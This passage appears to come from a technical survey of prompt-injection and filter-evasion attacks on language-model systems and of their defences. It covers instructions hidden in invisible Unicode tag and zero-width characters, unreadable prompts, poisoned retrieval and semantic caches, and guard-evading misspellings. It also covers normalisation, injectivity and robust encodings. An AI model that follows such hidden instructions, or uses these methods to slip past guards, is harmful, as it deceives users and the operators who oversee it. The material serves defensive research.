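| GPT-4o mini | 0.1% | 1.6% |

The tool let the models write a short Python program to decode the characters. But the high figures depend on the hints. Without hints, the models followed the hidden text in at most 1.1 per cent of cases without the tool and at most 11 per cent with it. An attacker who controls only a web page or an email can't normally add decoding instructions to the system message, so the lower rates better represent that kind of attack. The hidden instructions were also harmless, and a model might refuse dangerous ones.

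The results differed by company. With hints and the tool, Claude Opus 4 followed every instruction written in tag characters, while GPT-5.2 followed almost none. GPT-5.2 did follow about 70 per cent of the instructions written in zero-width binary. Graves suggests that the tokenisers treat the characters differently. OpenAI's service may instead remove tag characters before the model receives them, since a model that can decode zero-width binary with a few lines of Python should be able to decode tag characters too.

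Tests of consumer products also gave mixed results. In October 2025, Android Authority reported that the researcher Viktor Markopoulos had found Gemini, DeepSeek and Grok susceptible to ASCII smuggling, while Claude, ChatGPT and Copilot had protections. This is compatible with Graves's results for Claude, because he used the programming interface and often told the model how to decode the text. FireTail's *Peek a boo 🫣 emoji smuggling and modern LLMs* (2026) describes a test of text hidden in an emoji. The technique worked on Gemini and, on the second attempt, on Grok, but not on Meta's assistant, ChatGPT, DeepSeek or Claude.

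TechRadar's *Google says it won't fix this potentially concerning Gemini security issue* reports that the company regards the problem as social engineering (manipulating people), not a security bug. That is hard to accept for an assistant that summarises emails, because the user may only ask for a summary and has no way to notice the hidden text.

Criminals now use the technique. *Prompt Injection Goes After the Inbox* (Trent, 2026) reports that in October 2026 the email security company Sublime Security observed fake invoices for about $88,000 that contained instructions for AI email agents. The senders wrote the instructions in tag characters and put them in a part of the message formatted to be invisible.

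Other criminals use invisible characters against ordinary spam filters. *ASCII smuggling crosses over from AI prompt injection to phishing evasion* (Kochavi and Wolstencroft, 2026) describes emails in which these characters break up words before a filter processes them. Microsoft's detections rose from about 21,000 messages on 8 February 2026 to more than 1.3 million the next day, according to The News International's *Microsoft finds phishers using AI prompt-injection trick* (2026).

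### What each clean-up removes

The four standard normalisation forms don't remove variation selectors or tag characters, because neither has an official equivalent. trackr.live's *Invisible Unicode Tags Smuggle Instructions Past Your LLM Filter* makes this point about NFKC and tags. Operators need a separate step to delete these characters.

Two stronger Unicode operations delete "default-ignorable" characters, which software should normally display as nothing. NFKC_Casefold combines this with NFKC and lower-casing. The "skeleton" also maps lookalikes to a shared form. The Unicode Consortium designed it to catch deceptive names such as fake web addresses. *No Tokenizer, Still a Gap* (Nemecek, Xu and colleagues, 2026) used the skeleton to erase hidden watermarks made of the same kinds of characters.

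| Treatment | Zero-width characters | Variation selectors | Tag characters | Cyrillic а in a Latin word |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NFC or NFD | kept | kept | kept | kept |
| NFKC or NFKD | kept | kept | kept | kept |
| NFKC_Casefold | deleted | deleted | deleted | kept |
| Full skeleton | deleted | deleted | deleted | merged with a |
| Deleting control and format characters | deleted | kept | deleted | kept |
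| Rejecting mixed scripts | kept | kept | kept | rejected |

A filter for control and format characters misses all 256 variation selectors (fifth row), because Unicode classes them as combining marks, like accents. Deleting direction controls can leave the text in the wrong order, because the remaining characters stay in their stored order. Boucher recommends rearranging them into the order a reader would see.

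The skeleton is meant for comparing strings, so an operator could use it to check a suspicious word against a list. It is unsuitable for cleaning up a language model's input because it also replaces some ordinary characters with lookalikes. For example, "modern" becomes "rnodern" because m resembles r followed by n.

Rejecting mixed scripts works best within single words, because people often put an English name in a Russian sentence but seldom put a Cyrillic letter in an English word. The check misses a word written entirely in Cyrillic lookalikes, and it misses swaps within one alphabet, such as a capital I for a lowercase l. A stricter rule that allows only one script would reject ordinary Japanese text with Latin abbreviations.

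Boucher also tested a defence that draws the text as an image and converts it back with character-recognition software, so the model receives roughly what a person would see. In a translation test, the defence stopped every attack that used invisible characters, direction controls or deletions, and most that used lookalikes. But the software sometimes misread normal text, which lowered translation quality by 6.2 per cent, and the extra processing takes time.

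Programs can instead show invisible characters as symbols or warn the user about them. This would help someone about to paste a prompt or review a log, where, as FireTail points out, hidden text otherwise looks like a harmless emoji. Symbols and warnings do little for an agent that processes web pages unsupervised.

### What deletion breaks

Deleting tag characters damages some flag emoji. The flags of England, Scotland and Wales each consist of a black flag followed by invisible tags that spell a region code. Without the tags, only the black flag is left, so all three become the same input. AWS's *Defending LLM applications against Unicode character smuggling* recommends deleting tags and accepts that these flags turn into plain black ones.

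Variation selectors distinguish some colour emoji from plain symbols, and Japanese writers use them to specify the exact form of a character in a name. The zero-width joiner combines separate emoji into one, so that a woman and a laptop become a single picture of a woman at work.

The loss is more serious in scripts that need the joiners for spelling. Nemecek and colleagues exclude both joiners from their watermarks in Arabic script and in many South and South-East Asian scripts, because the joiners change how letters connect. In Persian, the verb *mi-khāham*, "I want", normally has a non-joiner after its prefix. If a filter removes it, the letters on either side join and the word is misspelled. A filter that looks harmless in English tests can therefore damage every message from some users.

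Deleting tag characters can create new ones. Java stores each tag character as two units, written here as H and L. If an attacker sends H, H, L, L, a filter deletes the middle pair, and the outer H and L then form a new tag character. AWS therefore repeats the deletion until the text stops changing, as *StruQ* does with chat markers. AWS's sample Java code also deletes leftover halves, but it identifies them from only the last 16 bits of each code point, so it would also remove some rare Chinese characters.

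Graves recommends filtering the patterns attackers use instead of whole categories of characters. An operator could allow tags only in a valid flag, joiners only between emoji or in scripts that need them, and a variation selector only after a character that has an official variant. Since each selector modifies the character before it, a run of 800 has no legitimate use. These rules would remove Gao's suffixes and most hidden messages while leaving Persian text and the Scottish flag intact. The guard and the target should both receive the filtered text. trackr.live advises scanning the raw request first, because logs of cleaned text would not show the attack.

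## Inside the model: can different token sequences become the same vector?

Even if the tokeniser gives two strings different tokens, the model could in principle still turn them into the same vector. Most chat models are decoder-only transformers, which process tokens through a stack of layers. Each layer updates every token's hidden state, a vector, using attention to bring in information from earlier tokens. The model predicts the next token from the last token's final hidden state. In Llama 3.1 8B, this vector contains 4,096 numbers, however long the prompt is. If two prompts produced the same final vector, the model would give them the same probabilities for the next token.

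In *Language Models Are Injective and Hence Invertible*, Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025) prove that, under standard assumptions, different token sequences almost surely (with probability one) produce different final states. This holds even though attention works by averaging vectors, and many different sets of numbers have the same average.

### Why exact collisions have probability zero

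A toy model with two parameters, a and b, shows the idea behind the proof. Suppose it gives one prompt the state a × b and another the state a + b. The two prompts collide if a and b are both 2, because both states are then 4. But if b changes to 2.1, the states become 4.2 and 4.1. On a graph of a against b, the collisions form curves with no area, so a point chosen at random has zero probability of landing on one.

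The same argument works for a real transformer if its output is a real-analytic function of its parameters, which means that a convergent power series describes the function near every point. Polynomials and exponentials are real-analytic, and so are the usual formula for attention and smooth activation functions such as GELU. The proof has five steps:

1. Take two different prompts, s and t. Let r(s; θ) be the final state for s when the model's parameters are θ, and let h(θ) = ‖r(s; θ) − r(t; θ)‖² be the squared distance between the two states. This function is also real-analytic.
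2. A real-analytic function is either zero everywhere or zero only on a set of measure zero, which is the equivalent of a curve with no area.
3. To rule out "zero everywhere", find one setting of the parameters that separates s and t. If they differ in length or in the last token, the final state can simply be that token's embedding plus its position. If they differ earlier, one attention head can focus almost entirely on the first difference.
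4. The vocabulary and the maximum prompt length are finite, so there are only finitely many pairs of prompts. Together, their collision sets still have measure zero. A model whose parameters start as random draws from a continuous distribution therefore has zero probability of starting with a collision.
5. Each training step replaces θ with θ − η∇L(θ), where L is the training loss and η is a step size between 0 and 1. This operation can stretch or bend a region of parameter values, but it can't squash a region that has volume into a set of measure zero. After any finite number of steps, the probability of a collision is still zero.

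The theorem doesn't rule out collisions that someone creates on purpose. If two tokens have the same embedding, swapping one for the other doesn't change what the model receives. Someone who can edit a model's weights could copy one row of the embedding table over another, with much the same effect as giving "deny" and "allow" the same identifier in the vocabulary file.

The proof also treats parameters as real numbers with unlimited digits. A computer stores each number with limited precision, so all the models it can represent form a set of measure zero, and an event with probability zero in the theorem could still happen in practice. *Transformer Injectivity & Geometric Robustness* (von Strauss, 2025) adds that the argument doesn't cover some common training methods, such as clipping large gradients or updating the parameters at low precision. Whether real models have collisions is therefore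 partly an empirical question.

### Searching for collisions

Nikolaou and colleagues tested six models on 100,000 texts from Wikipedia, web pages, computer code and other sources. For each model, they compared the last token's hidden state for every pair of texts, about 5 billion pairs. They counted two states as a collision if they were less than 0.000001 apart, and found no collisions. In Llama 3.1 8B, the closest pair was 0.001 apart in the first layer and 0.620 apart in the last.

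A random sample might miss the hardest cases, so the researchers also took the ten prompts whose states were closest together and extended each one with every token in the vocabulary in turn. For Gemma 3 1B, this gave about 343 billion pairs, again without a collision. These pairs still cover only a tiny share of all possible prompts. Gemma's vocabulary is so large that single-token prompts alone form 34 billion pairs.

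They also showed that the hidden states contain enough information to recover the prompt. Their algorithm, SIPIT, needs the states of all the tokens at one layer. The first state depends only on the first token, so the algorithm tries different tokens until one reproduces that state. It then keeps that token and repeats the process for each later one. It recovered all 100 test prompts from GPT-2 Small exactly, taking 28 seconds on average for 20 tokens. A company that stores hidden states is therefore effectively storing its users' text.

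### What rounding does

Developers often quantise models, storing their numbers with fewer digits to save memory and time. This rounding is an obvious way for collisions to arise, because it can make two different vectors identical.

Von Strauss ran Llama 3 and Qwen models with 0.5 to 8 billion parameters on up to 100,000 texts, then rounded the hidden states. There were no collisions at the models' usual 16-bit precision or at 8 bits, which allows 256 levels per number. At 4 bits, which allows only 16 levels, Llama 3.1 8B Instruct had 1,713 colliding pairs, mostly in its deeper layers.

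Two vectors can't meet if each moves less than half the distance between them. If the closest pair of states is a distance m apart and each state has d numbers, rounding in steps of size δ can't cause a collision as long as

δ < m / √d.

For Llama 3.1 8B, √d is 64. If m were 10, any step below about 0.16 would be safe. Steps of about that size cover numbers from about −20 to 20 with 8 bits, but only from about −1.2 to 1.2 with 4 bits. Numbers outside that range require larger steps, which may cause collisions. Von Strauss used one step size for each whole layer and based it on the largest number in that layer, so a few extreme values made the rounding coarser for all the others. A more careful method might have caused fewer collisions.

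Nikolaou and colleagues found no collisions at 4 bits, but they rounded the model's weights instead of its hidden states. Rounding the weights produces a slightly different model, which can still give every prompt its own state. In their tests, the smallest distance between states grew by a factor of 1.5 to 5.2. Von Strauss ran the model normally and rounded the states afterwards, so those collisions didn't affect the model's replies, though they would matter to someone who stores or compares compressed states.

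Counting shows that some exact collisions must exist at 16-bit precision. Llama 3.1 8B's final state has 4,096 numbers of 16 bits each, or 65,536 bits. Its vocabulary has about 128,000 tokens, so choosing one takes about 17 bits. There are more possible 3,900-token prompts than possible final states, so some of these prompts must share a state. Compression forces collisions here because the final state has a fixed size, unlike a tokeniser's output, which can vary in length. But counting doesn't show how to find such a pair. The model also keeps the states of earlier tokens and uses them when it continues its reply, so two colliding prompts could still get different answers after the first token.

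### Long, repetitive prompts

Two different states can also be so close that the difference has no practical effect. Barbero, Banino and colleagues (2024) prove in *Transformers need glasses!* that this happens with certain long prompts. They compare a sequence with the same sequence plus one more copy of its last token. If information about a token's position fades with distance, the two final states become arbitrarily close as the sequences get longer.

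Averages behave in a similar way. The average of a zero followed by n ones is n/(n + 1). One more one changes the average by

1 / ((n + 1)(n + 2)).

With ten ones, the change is about 0.0076. With a thousand, it is about 0.000001. The change never reaches zero, but a computer may round it away. In bfloat16, a 16-bit format that many language models use, the averages for 1,000 and 1,001 ones both round to exactly 1.

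Barbero and colleagues measured the effect in Gemma 7B by asking it to count the ones in a sequence. With about 50 ones, adding another changed the final state by little more than the smallest difference the computer could represent. Sequences of varied digits stayed distinct at greater lengths. They also asked Google's Gemini 1.5 for the last digit of a row of ones ending in a zero. Once the row reached about 300 digits, the model began to answer "one". In a copying task with Gemma, adding a comma after every third digit kept the states well apart.

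This result is compatible with the injectivity theorem. Nikolaou and colleagues prove that the distance between two states is almost surely greater than zero, but they don't say how much greater. Barbero and colleagues prove that for some pairs of prompts, this distance shrinks towards zero as the prompts get longer. The large collision searches used mostly ordinary text and code, so they provide little evidence about prompts made of one repeated digit. A better test of the worst case would compare long repetitive sequences that differ by one token.

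An attacker would find this kind of collapse hard to exploit. The theorem concerns prompts that differ only by a repeated token, and these usually mean almost the same thing. To disguise a request, the attacker needs a prompt that looks different to a guard or a person but has a similar effect on the target model.

### Unreadable prompts with similar replies

Such prompts need not produce the same hidden states as the original, because a model can give similar predictions from different states. To find them, researchers need a way of comparing the replies that two prompts produce. A common choice is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero only if the probabilities of all replies are identical. Suppose a model answers one prompt "yes" 80 per cent of the time and "no" 20 per cent, while another prompt gets 70 and 30 per cent. The divergence is

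0.8 × ln(0.8/0.7) + 0.2 × ln(0.2/0.3) ≈ 0.026.

If the second prompt got 20 per cent "yes" and 80 per cent "no", it would be about 0.83. The unit is the nat.

*Hidden-State Privacy Has an Empty Middle* (Bell, 2026) gives an example of different hidden states that produce similar predictions. Bell deleted the part of a middle-layer state that lay along 128 chosen directions, which changed the next-token probabilities by only 0.06 nats in Mistral 7B and 0.20 in Qwen3 14B. In GPT-2 models, deleting those directions had a larger effect relative to keeping only them, so the result may depend on a model's design and training.

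Prompts can differ just as freely. Melamed, McCabe and colleagues (2023), in *Prompts have evil twins*, searched for unreadable prompts that produce nearly the same replies as normal ones. They started with 100 harmless prompts and generated 100 replies to each with Vicuna 7B, an open-weight chat model. They then used GCG, the search method behind many jailbreak suffixes, to find a token sequence that made those replies as probable as possible. This is equivalent to minimising an estimate of the KL divergence

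d(p*‖p) = average of [log P(reply | p*) − log P(reply | p)],

where p* is the original prompt, p is the new one, and the average is over replies to p*.

For comparison, GPT-4 guessed the original prompt from the same replies. The table shows three examples. Lower numbers mean that a prompt's replies were closer to those of the original prompt.

| Original prompt | GPT-4's guess | Divergence of the guess | Divergence of the unreadable prompt |
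|---|---|---|---|
| Describe the star formation process. | What leads to the creation of new stars? | 16.3 | 4.4 |
| Name two ways to aerate soil. | How can I aerate soil in my garden? | 19.4 | 3.7 |
| Offer an opinion on the problems that could arise from using AI. | A question about which issues AI might cause | 14.0 | 4.3 |

The search found a closer prompt in 92 per cent of cases when it started from GPT-4's guess, but in only 54 per cent when it started from arbitrary tokens. The comparison doesn't show that gibberish works better than a careful paraphrase, because GPT-4 didn't have the original prompts and some of its guesses left out details such as "two ways".

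Calling the prompts "twins" also overstates their similarity. A divergence of 3.7 nats means that a typical reply is about 40 times as probable after the original prompt as after the unreadable one. Many of the unreadable prompts also keep important words. The one about soil contains "aerate soil", the Hungarian word for "two" and a fragment with "ways" in it, surrounded by nonsense. The nonsense still affects the replies. Replacing a single token with the unknown token usually changed the replies more when the prompt was unreadable than when it was normal.

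Melamed and colleagues then gave the 100 unreadable prompts to other models, and GPT-4 judged whether each reply faithfully answered the original prompt. Gemini Pro got the top rating for 75 prompts, GPT-4 for 62 and Claude 3 Haiku for 36. Vicuna 7B, the model the researchers had designed the prompts for, got it for 71. An attacker could therefore design a prompt on an open-weight model and try it on a closed one. These models are now old, so the experiment doesn't show how well current models interpret such prompts.

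The experiment didn't test harmful requests or guard models. A guard might still recognise the important words that survive in the altered prompt. As defences, Melamed and colleagues suggest rejecting text to which a language model assigns very low probability, and paraphrasing prompts before the target model receives them. When they changed the search to favour more fluent prompts, the replies matched those to the original prompt less closely, so an attacker trying to pass the probability check would probably have to accept a less close match.

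### Whole texts in a single vector

Near-equality is a bigger problem for systems that represent a whole text by one fixed-length vector, called a text embedding, which is different from the embedding of a single token. A search engine can compare a question's vector with those of millions of documents, and a filter can classify a prompt by its vector. Comparisons usually use cosine similarity, which has a maximum of 1. If the system accepts any pair above a threshold, two texts can count as a match without having the same vector.

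Song, Rush and Shmatikov (2020), in *Adversarial Semantic Collisions*, used full access to each model to search for unrelated texts that it would judge to be similar. Their method first treats each position in the text as a weighted mixture of words, so that it can use gradients to adjust the weights. It then chooses actual words and repeats the process. The researchers excluded the words of the original text and others with high similarity scores, so the method couldn't succeed by copying them.

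One of their targets was a dialogue system that picks the best of 20 replies by comparing the conversation's vector with each reply's vector. It ranked the attackers' text first 99.8 per cent of the time when that text could be gibberish, and 86.0 per cent when it had to read more naturally. Similar attacks worked on models that process both texts together instead of comparing separate vectors. In a document search, adding a gibberish sentence moved about half of the irrelevant articles from below rank 900 into the top ten.

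Checking for improbable text works well against gibberish but poorly against natural wording. In the dialogue test, a threshold that caught 90 per cent of the gibberish attacks also rejected 5.2 per cent of real text. A threshold that caught 90 per cent of the naturally worded attacks rejected 93.8 per cent of real text. Some attacks still worked on a second model trained from the same starting point, but none of those designed for a BERT paraphrase detector worked on one based on RoBERTa.

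### Poisoned search results and filters

Many AI assistants search a collection of documents and pass the best matches to a language model, a method called retrieval-augmented generation. An attacker who can add documents to the collection can write passages whose vectors are close to those of likely questions. *TROPT* (2026) describes such an attack on a collection of about 8 million passages. Adding ten passages made the attacker's content appear in the top results for most questions about Harry Potter. The attack also worked on commercial embedding models that the researchers could use only through an API.

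Simple filters don't reliably stop fluent passages. *SilentRetrieval* (2026) tested several defences and found that the most effective was to combine checks on the search results with limits on each passage's influence on the answer. *RAGPart & RAGMask* (2025) splits each document into fragments, computes a vector for each and averages the vectors, so a few malicious words affect only part of the average. If the system mixed the fragments before computing a vector, those words could still dominate the result. *ProGRank* (2026) reranks passages using signals from the retrieval model and needs no extra training. However, it cites benchmarks in which attackers weakened many defences by adapting to them.

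Some attacks on vector-based filters are easier to prevent. *Jailbreaking LLMs' Safeguard with Universal Magic Words for Text Embedding Models* (2025) found words that make such filters less accurate when an attacker adds them to a text. The paper's defence is to subtract the average vector of a large collection of texts, ē, from each text's vector, e(s), and rescale the result to length one:

(e(s) − ē) / ‖e(s) − ē‖.

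This helps because text vectors often share a large component, which can hide the differences between them. For example, the vectors (10, 1) and (10, −1) have a cosine similarity of 0.98. Subtracting an average of (10, 0) leaves (0, 1) and (0, −1), which point in opposite directions. On one embedding model, the correction removed most or all of the harm from the magic words. It also made three classifiers more accurate on ordinary text and required no retraining.

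### Poisoned caches

An attacker can also use text vectors to make a service answer a user's question with the answer to a different question. To save time and money, some services keep a semantic cache of earlier questions and their answers. If the vector of a new question is close enough to that of a stored question, the service returns the stored answer without running the language model.

Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *From Similarity to Vulnerability*, attacked caches that several users share. The attacker guesses a question that a victim is likely to ask, adds a suffix to a malicious prompt so that the prompt's vector is close to the question's, and sends the prompt to the service. The service stores its reply and returns it when the victim asks the question. The attacker can design the suffix on a public embedding model and detect a match by timing the service, because stored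 replies come back faster.

In a test with 50 ordinary questions, the strongest version of the attack made the cache return the attacker's entry 86.9 per cent of the time. The rate was 80.6 per cent on AWS Bedrock and 88.3 per cent on Azure, both commercial services. Knowing the service's embedding model helps the attacker. The attack succeeded over 92 per cent of the time when the attacker used the same model as the service, and between 50 and 87 per cent of the time with a different one. In a demonstration with a financial agent, a user asked about market news and the cache returned an instruction to sell 5,000 shares.

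Zhang and colleagues compare the cache to a hash function, which turns a text of any length into a short code. A secure hash changes completely if one letter of the text changes, but a semantic cache has to give similar questions similar codes. They also derive a minimum error rate. If a stored answer is correct for a share q of all questions and the cache returns it for a share h, at least 1 − q/h of those returns must be wrong. For example, if the answer is correct for 3 questions in 1,000 but the cache returns it for 4, at least a quarter of the returns are errors. The bound allows for zero errors if the cache is strict enough that h is no larger than q, so it doesn't prove that every semantic cache is vulnerable, and the experiments are stronger evidence of vulnerability.

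Giving each user a separate cache stops attacks between users, but far fewer questions then match a stored one. Adding a secret string to every question before computing its vector lets users share a cache, but it lowered the attack's hit rate by at most 21 percentage points.

*LaCache* (Liang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) proposes checking the answer as well as the question. When the cache finds a match, a small language model writes the first 20 tokens of a new answer. The service returns the stored answer only if the vector for its first 20 tokens is similar to the vector for the new ones. An attacker can choose almost any wording for the malicious question, but the stored answer has to differ from the correct one to do harm.

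The table compares this defence with three others. Two reject text to which a language model assigns low probability, and the third uses a language model to check whether a question looks malicious. The figures show how often the cache returned the attacker's answer, counting only malicious prompts that had produced the intended reply. The last column shows how often the cache recognised harmless paraphrases.

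| Defence | Unrelated question with a suffix | Request to print a given reply | Request to ignore the question | False background text | Harmless paraphrases |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 80% | 91% | 95% | 97% | 100% |
| Improbable questions | 65% | 87% | 93% | 97% | 95% |
| Improbable questions and answers | 52% | 58% | 72% | 41% | 95% |
| Language model as judge | 1% | 47% | 44% | 87% | 99% |
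| LaCache | 0% | 4% | 1% | 14% | 93% |

Liang and colleagues also tested the defence against attackers who knew about it and tried to make the malicious answer begin like the correct one. One type of attack succeeded in only 4 of 200 attempts, and another in none of 200. The defence has a mathematical guarantee, but it covers only malicious answers that differ clearly and early from the correct one, not subtle misinformation.

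An attacker can also ask for the correct answer first and the malicious part after it, so that the first 20 tokens match. This worked in 17 per cent of attempts. Checking more tokens might catch some of these answers, but the service would have to generate more of each reply and would lose part of the saving from the cache.

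## Robust Encodings and byte-level models: choosing which strings count as the same

A semantic cache treats two questions as the same if their vectors are close. Designers can also decide before the model runs which strings will become the same input, as Meta did when it made Prompt Guard 2 delete spaces. *Robust Encodings* (Jones, Jia and colleagues, 2020) gave a word and its typos a single code, so that a classifier couldn't react to the difference. Byte-level models instead keep every string distinct.

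### Merging words with their typos

Jones and colleagues assume an attacker who can make one typo in every word of a sentence. Each typo inserts, deletes or replaces a letter, or swaps two neighbouring ones, without changing the word's first or last letter. Even "the movie was miserable" has 431,842,320 versions under these rules, and the film reviews in one of their datasets had about 10⁹⁷ on average, too many to test one by one.

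Their defence puts an encoding function, α, in front of the classifier, g. It replaces each word of a sentence x with a code, and the classifier receives only the codes:

f(x) = g(α(x)).

A good encoding needs stability, meaning that a word's typos produce few different codes, and fidelity, meaning that different words usually keep different codes. These goals conflict. Giving every sentence the same code would be perfectly stable but useless, and leaving every sentence unchanged would preserve all the information but offer no protection against typos.

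To balance stability and fidelity, Robust Encodings groups 100,000 frequent English words into clusters and gives each cluster one code. Two words are linked if the same typo could come from either. For example, "at" and "aunt" can both become "aut", while "at" and "abet" can both become "aet". The simpler clustering method maximises stability by putting words in the same cluster if they are linked directly or through other words. But this also groups "at" with "about", because each shares a typo with the rare word "abet".

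The other method starts with every word in its own cluster. It repeatedly merges the two clusters that most improve the score

Φ = γ × fidelity + (1 − γ) × stability,

and stops when no merger helps. The weight γ lies between 0 and 1. If a typo could come from several words, it gets the code of the most frequent one. A string that isn't a typo of any listed word gets a shared code for unknown words.

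### Checking every typo at once

Since many typos share a code, a program can check the possible codes instead of the possible spellings. Suppose a sentence has ten words and each can be spelled 100 ways, which gives 10²⁰ versions of the sentence. If eight of the words have one possible code each and the other two have two each, there are only four encoded sentences. The program can run the classifier on all four, and if the classifier is right each time, no combination of allowed typos can make it fail.

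This check is exact, whereas an ordinary attack search can miss failures. In the film reviews, 66 per cent of test sentences had just one possible encoding. Jones and colleagues counted the attacker as successful in the 0.009 per cent of test cases with more than 10,000 encodings.

They tested the method on six English classification tasks, such as judging sentiment or recognising duplicate questions. The table shows average accuracy.

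| System | No typos | Typos found by a search | Every allowed typo |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 86.2% | 6.6% | too many to check |
| BERT trained with random typos | 83.1% | 12.2% | too many to check |
| Spelling corrector and BERT | 78.2% | 35.3% | too many to check |
| Robust encodings, all linked words merged | 72.7% | 70.6% | 70.0% |
| Robust encodings, balanced clusters | 76.1% | 73.4% | 71.3% |

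The true worst-case figures for the first three systems are probably even lower, because the search covered only a tiny fraction of the typos. But the balanced encodings also raised the error rate on ordinary text from 13.8 to 23.9 per cent, which is a serious drawback for a guard model because most of the messages it checks are harmless.

The guarantee also covers only the typos on the list. HiddenLayer's "finstructions" changes the first letter of a word, so the encoder would give it the code for unknown words and the classifier would not receive the keyword. Adding such changes to the list would extend the guarantee to them but link more real words to each other.

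### When two real words share a code

Swapping two letters turns "unite" into "untie", so each word is an allowed typo of the other. Suppose these are the only words in the vocabulary, and "unite" accounts for 90 per cent of uses.

The stability score is minus the average number of codes that a word and its typos can produce. With separate codes, each word can produce both, so the score is −2. If the words share a code, it is −1. The fidelity score is 0 with separate codes. If two words with frequencies p and 1 − p share a code, it is −2p(1 − p), or −0.18 here. Jones and colleagues set γ to 0.3, which gives

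- separate codes: 0.3 × 0 + 0.7 × (−2) = −1.40
- shared code: 0.3 × (−0.18) + 0.7 × (−1) ≈ −0.75

The shared code has the higher score, so the method merges the words. A classifier that sorts instructions into "fasten" and "release" then receives the same input for "unite the ropes" and "untie the ropes". Its most accurate strategy is to always answer "fasten", which is right 90 per cent of the time but wrong for every request to untie something, even with no attacker involved.

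The example also shows that the accuracy test assumes a typo never changes the correct answer. If an attacker turns "unite" into "untie", the test still counts "fasten" as correct, even though anyone reading "untie" would release the ropes.

### Too sensitive or too invariant

An adversarial example is an input that someone designs to make a model fail. A model is excessively sensitive if a harmless change alters its output, and excessively invariant if a meaningful change does not. Let f(x) be the model's label for an input and O(x) the label a careful person would give. If the model labels x correctly and x′ is an altered version, the two failures are

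- excessive sensitivity: O(x′) = O(x), but f(x′) ≠ f(x)
- excessive invariance: O(x′) ≠ O(x), but f(x′) = f(x)

A guard that flags "instructions" but not "finstructions" is too sensitive to small changes in spelling. Prompt Guard 2 is too invariant when it gives "now here" and "nowhere" the same score, because the space changes the meaning.

*Excessive Invariance Causes Adversarial Vulnerability* (Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues, 2018) shows an extreme case of invariance. The researchers built an image classifier that can also run backwards. They combined its 1,000 class scores for one photograph with its remaining internal numbers for another, then ran it in reverse. The new image looked like the second photograph but got exactly the same scores as the first. The researchers partly blame the usual training loss, which rewards a classifier for finding enough evidence to predict the label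 but not for using all the evidence that matters.

*Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations* (Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues, 2020) shows that training a model to ignore harmless changes can also make it ignore meaningful ones. Many defences train a model to keep its answer for every input within a distance ε of the original. Suppose the nearest input with a different meaning is at distance 3 and a harmless variation is at distance 5. With ε set to 2, the model may still fail on the harmless variation. Raising ε to 5 covers that variation but also trains the model to ignore the meaningful change, so no value of ε prevents both failures.

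A distance measure would solve this problem if it always placed inputs with the same meaning closer together than inputs with different meanings. But Tramèr and colleagues prove that finding such a measure is as hard as building a perfect classifier, because anyone who had it could label an input by copying the label of its nearest labelled neighbour.

They tested the argument on handwritten digits. One defended model had been proven to classify at least 87 per cent of test images correctly even if every pixel changed by up to 0.4 on a scale from 0 to 1. One of the researchers edited 50 digits by hand within this limit, and most then looked like different digits to other people. The model agreed with those people only 12 per cent of the time. The proof was correct, but it relied on the assumption that such changes don't turn one digit into another.

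A comparison with an undefended model supports the claim of a trade-off. When people relabelled automatically altered digits, the undefended model's labels matched theirs 51 per cent of the time, while those of five defended models matched between 8 and 27 per cent of the time. Jacobsen (2019), in *Exploiting Excessive Invariance caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness*, had already reported that image classifiers with this kind of defence were more vulnerable to meaningful changes than undefended ones.

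### How far the image results apply to text

The number of changed letters is a poor measure of change in meaning too, since "untie" is one swap away from "unite" but several edits away from "loosen". Chen, Ji and Evans (2022) tested for the same trade-off in *Balanced Adversarial Training* by training classifiers to ignore synonyms and then attacking them with antonyms. In one example, BERT still treated two questions as duplicates after "difference" in one of them became "sameness".

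The table shows how often each attack succeeded when BERT had to judge whether one sentence follows from another.

| Training method | Synonym attack | Antonym attack |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 36.6% | 57.5% |
| Random synonyms (SAFER) | 10.6% | 63.3% |
| Synonyms chosen to cause errors (A2T) | 21.7% | 56.5% |
| Balanced training with synonyms and antonyms | 25.7% | 34.3% |

Training with random synonyms made both BERT and RoBERTa more vulnerable to antonyms, with the larger increase in RoBERTa, from 55.9 to 67.2 per cent. But A2T protected BERT against many synonym attacks without making it more vulnerable to antonyms. Balanced training, which also teaches the model to separate a sentence from versions with antonyms, reduced both kinds of failure. The trade-off in text therefore seems to depend on the training method, although these results come from older classifiers and only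 a few tasks.

It also depends on which changes the designer treats as harmless. Merging the two Unicode spellings of ú loses nothing a reader would notice, but merging all one-letter typos also merges some real words. Further training can correct a model that has learned to ignore a meaningful difference, but it can't restore the difference between two words that the encoder has merged.

### Reading bytes instead of pieces of words

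A byte-level model has no learned vocabulary, so it doesn't need to split words into tokens. The word "teapot" reaches it as the six byte values 116, 101, 97, 112, 111 and 116. The letter ú is 195, 186 when stored as one code point, and 117, 204, 129 when stored as a plain u with a combining accent. *ByT5* (Xue, Barua and colleagues, 2021) showed that an ordinary transformer needs few changes to work this way, and reported that the byte-level model coped much better with noisy text than its token-based counterpart. ByT5 has 259 vocabulary entries, three more than the number of possible bytes.

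The likely reason is that a small change in spelling makes only a small change to a byte-level model's input. Changing "instructions" to "finstructions" adds one byte and leaves the others in order, but byte-pair encoding replaces the single token "instructions" with three different ones. Tao, Friedland and Kong (2026) measured this effect across five families of tokenisers in *When Is Noise Response Universal?* Replacing one character typically changed 2.7 to 3.7 tokens, whereas deleting a whole word changed only 1.0 to 1.7.

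The researchers then gave four encoders the same final training and replaced about 10 per cent of the characters in their input. CANINE, which works on single characters, kept 70 per cent of its score on a sentence-similarity test, while BERT, RoBERTa and DistilBERT kept between 49 and 55 per cent. When they deleted words instead, all four encoders kept 85 to 90 per cent of their scores. The encoders had different pretraining, so tokenisation may not explain the whole gap.

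TokSuite's fourteen matched models allow a better-controlled comparison. The table shows the fraction of its original accuracy that a model lost when Altıntaş and colleagues altered the questions. The overall average also covers changes not shown here, such as those involving mathematical notation.

| Tokeniser | English spelling and grammar | English noise | Noise in other languages | Unicode styling | Overall average |
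|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TokenMonster | 0.08 | 0.10 | 0.18 | 0.51 | 0.17 |
| ByT5 | 0.04 | 0.14 | 0.18 | 0.53 | 0.22 |
| XGLM | 0.10 | 0.12 | 0.22 | 0.11 | 0.22 |
| GPT-4o | 0.08 | 0.16 | 0.19 | 0.55 | 0.24 |
| Llama 3.2 | 0.11 | 0.15 | 0.24 | 0.59 | 0.26 |
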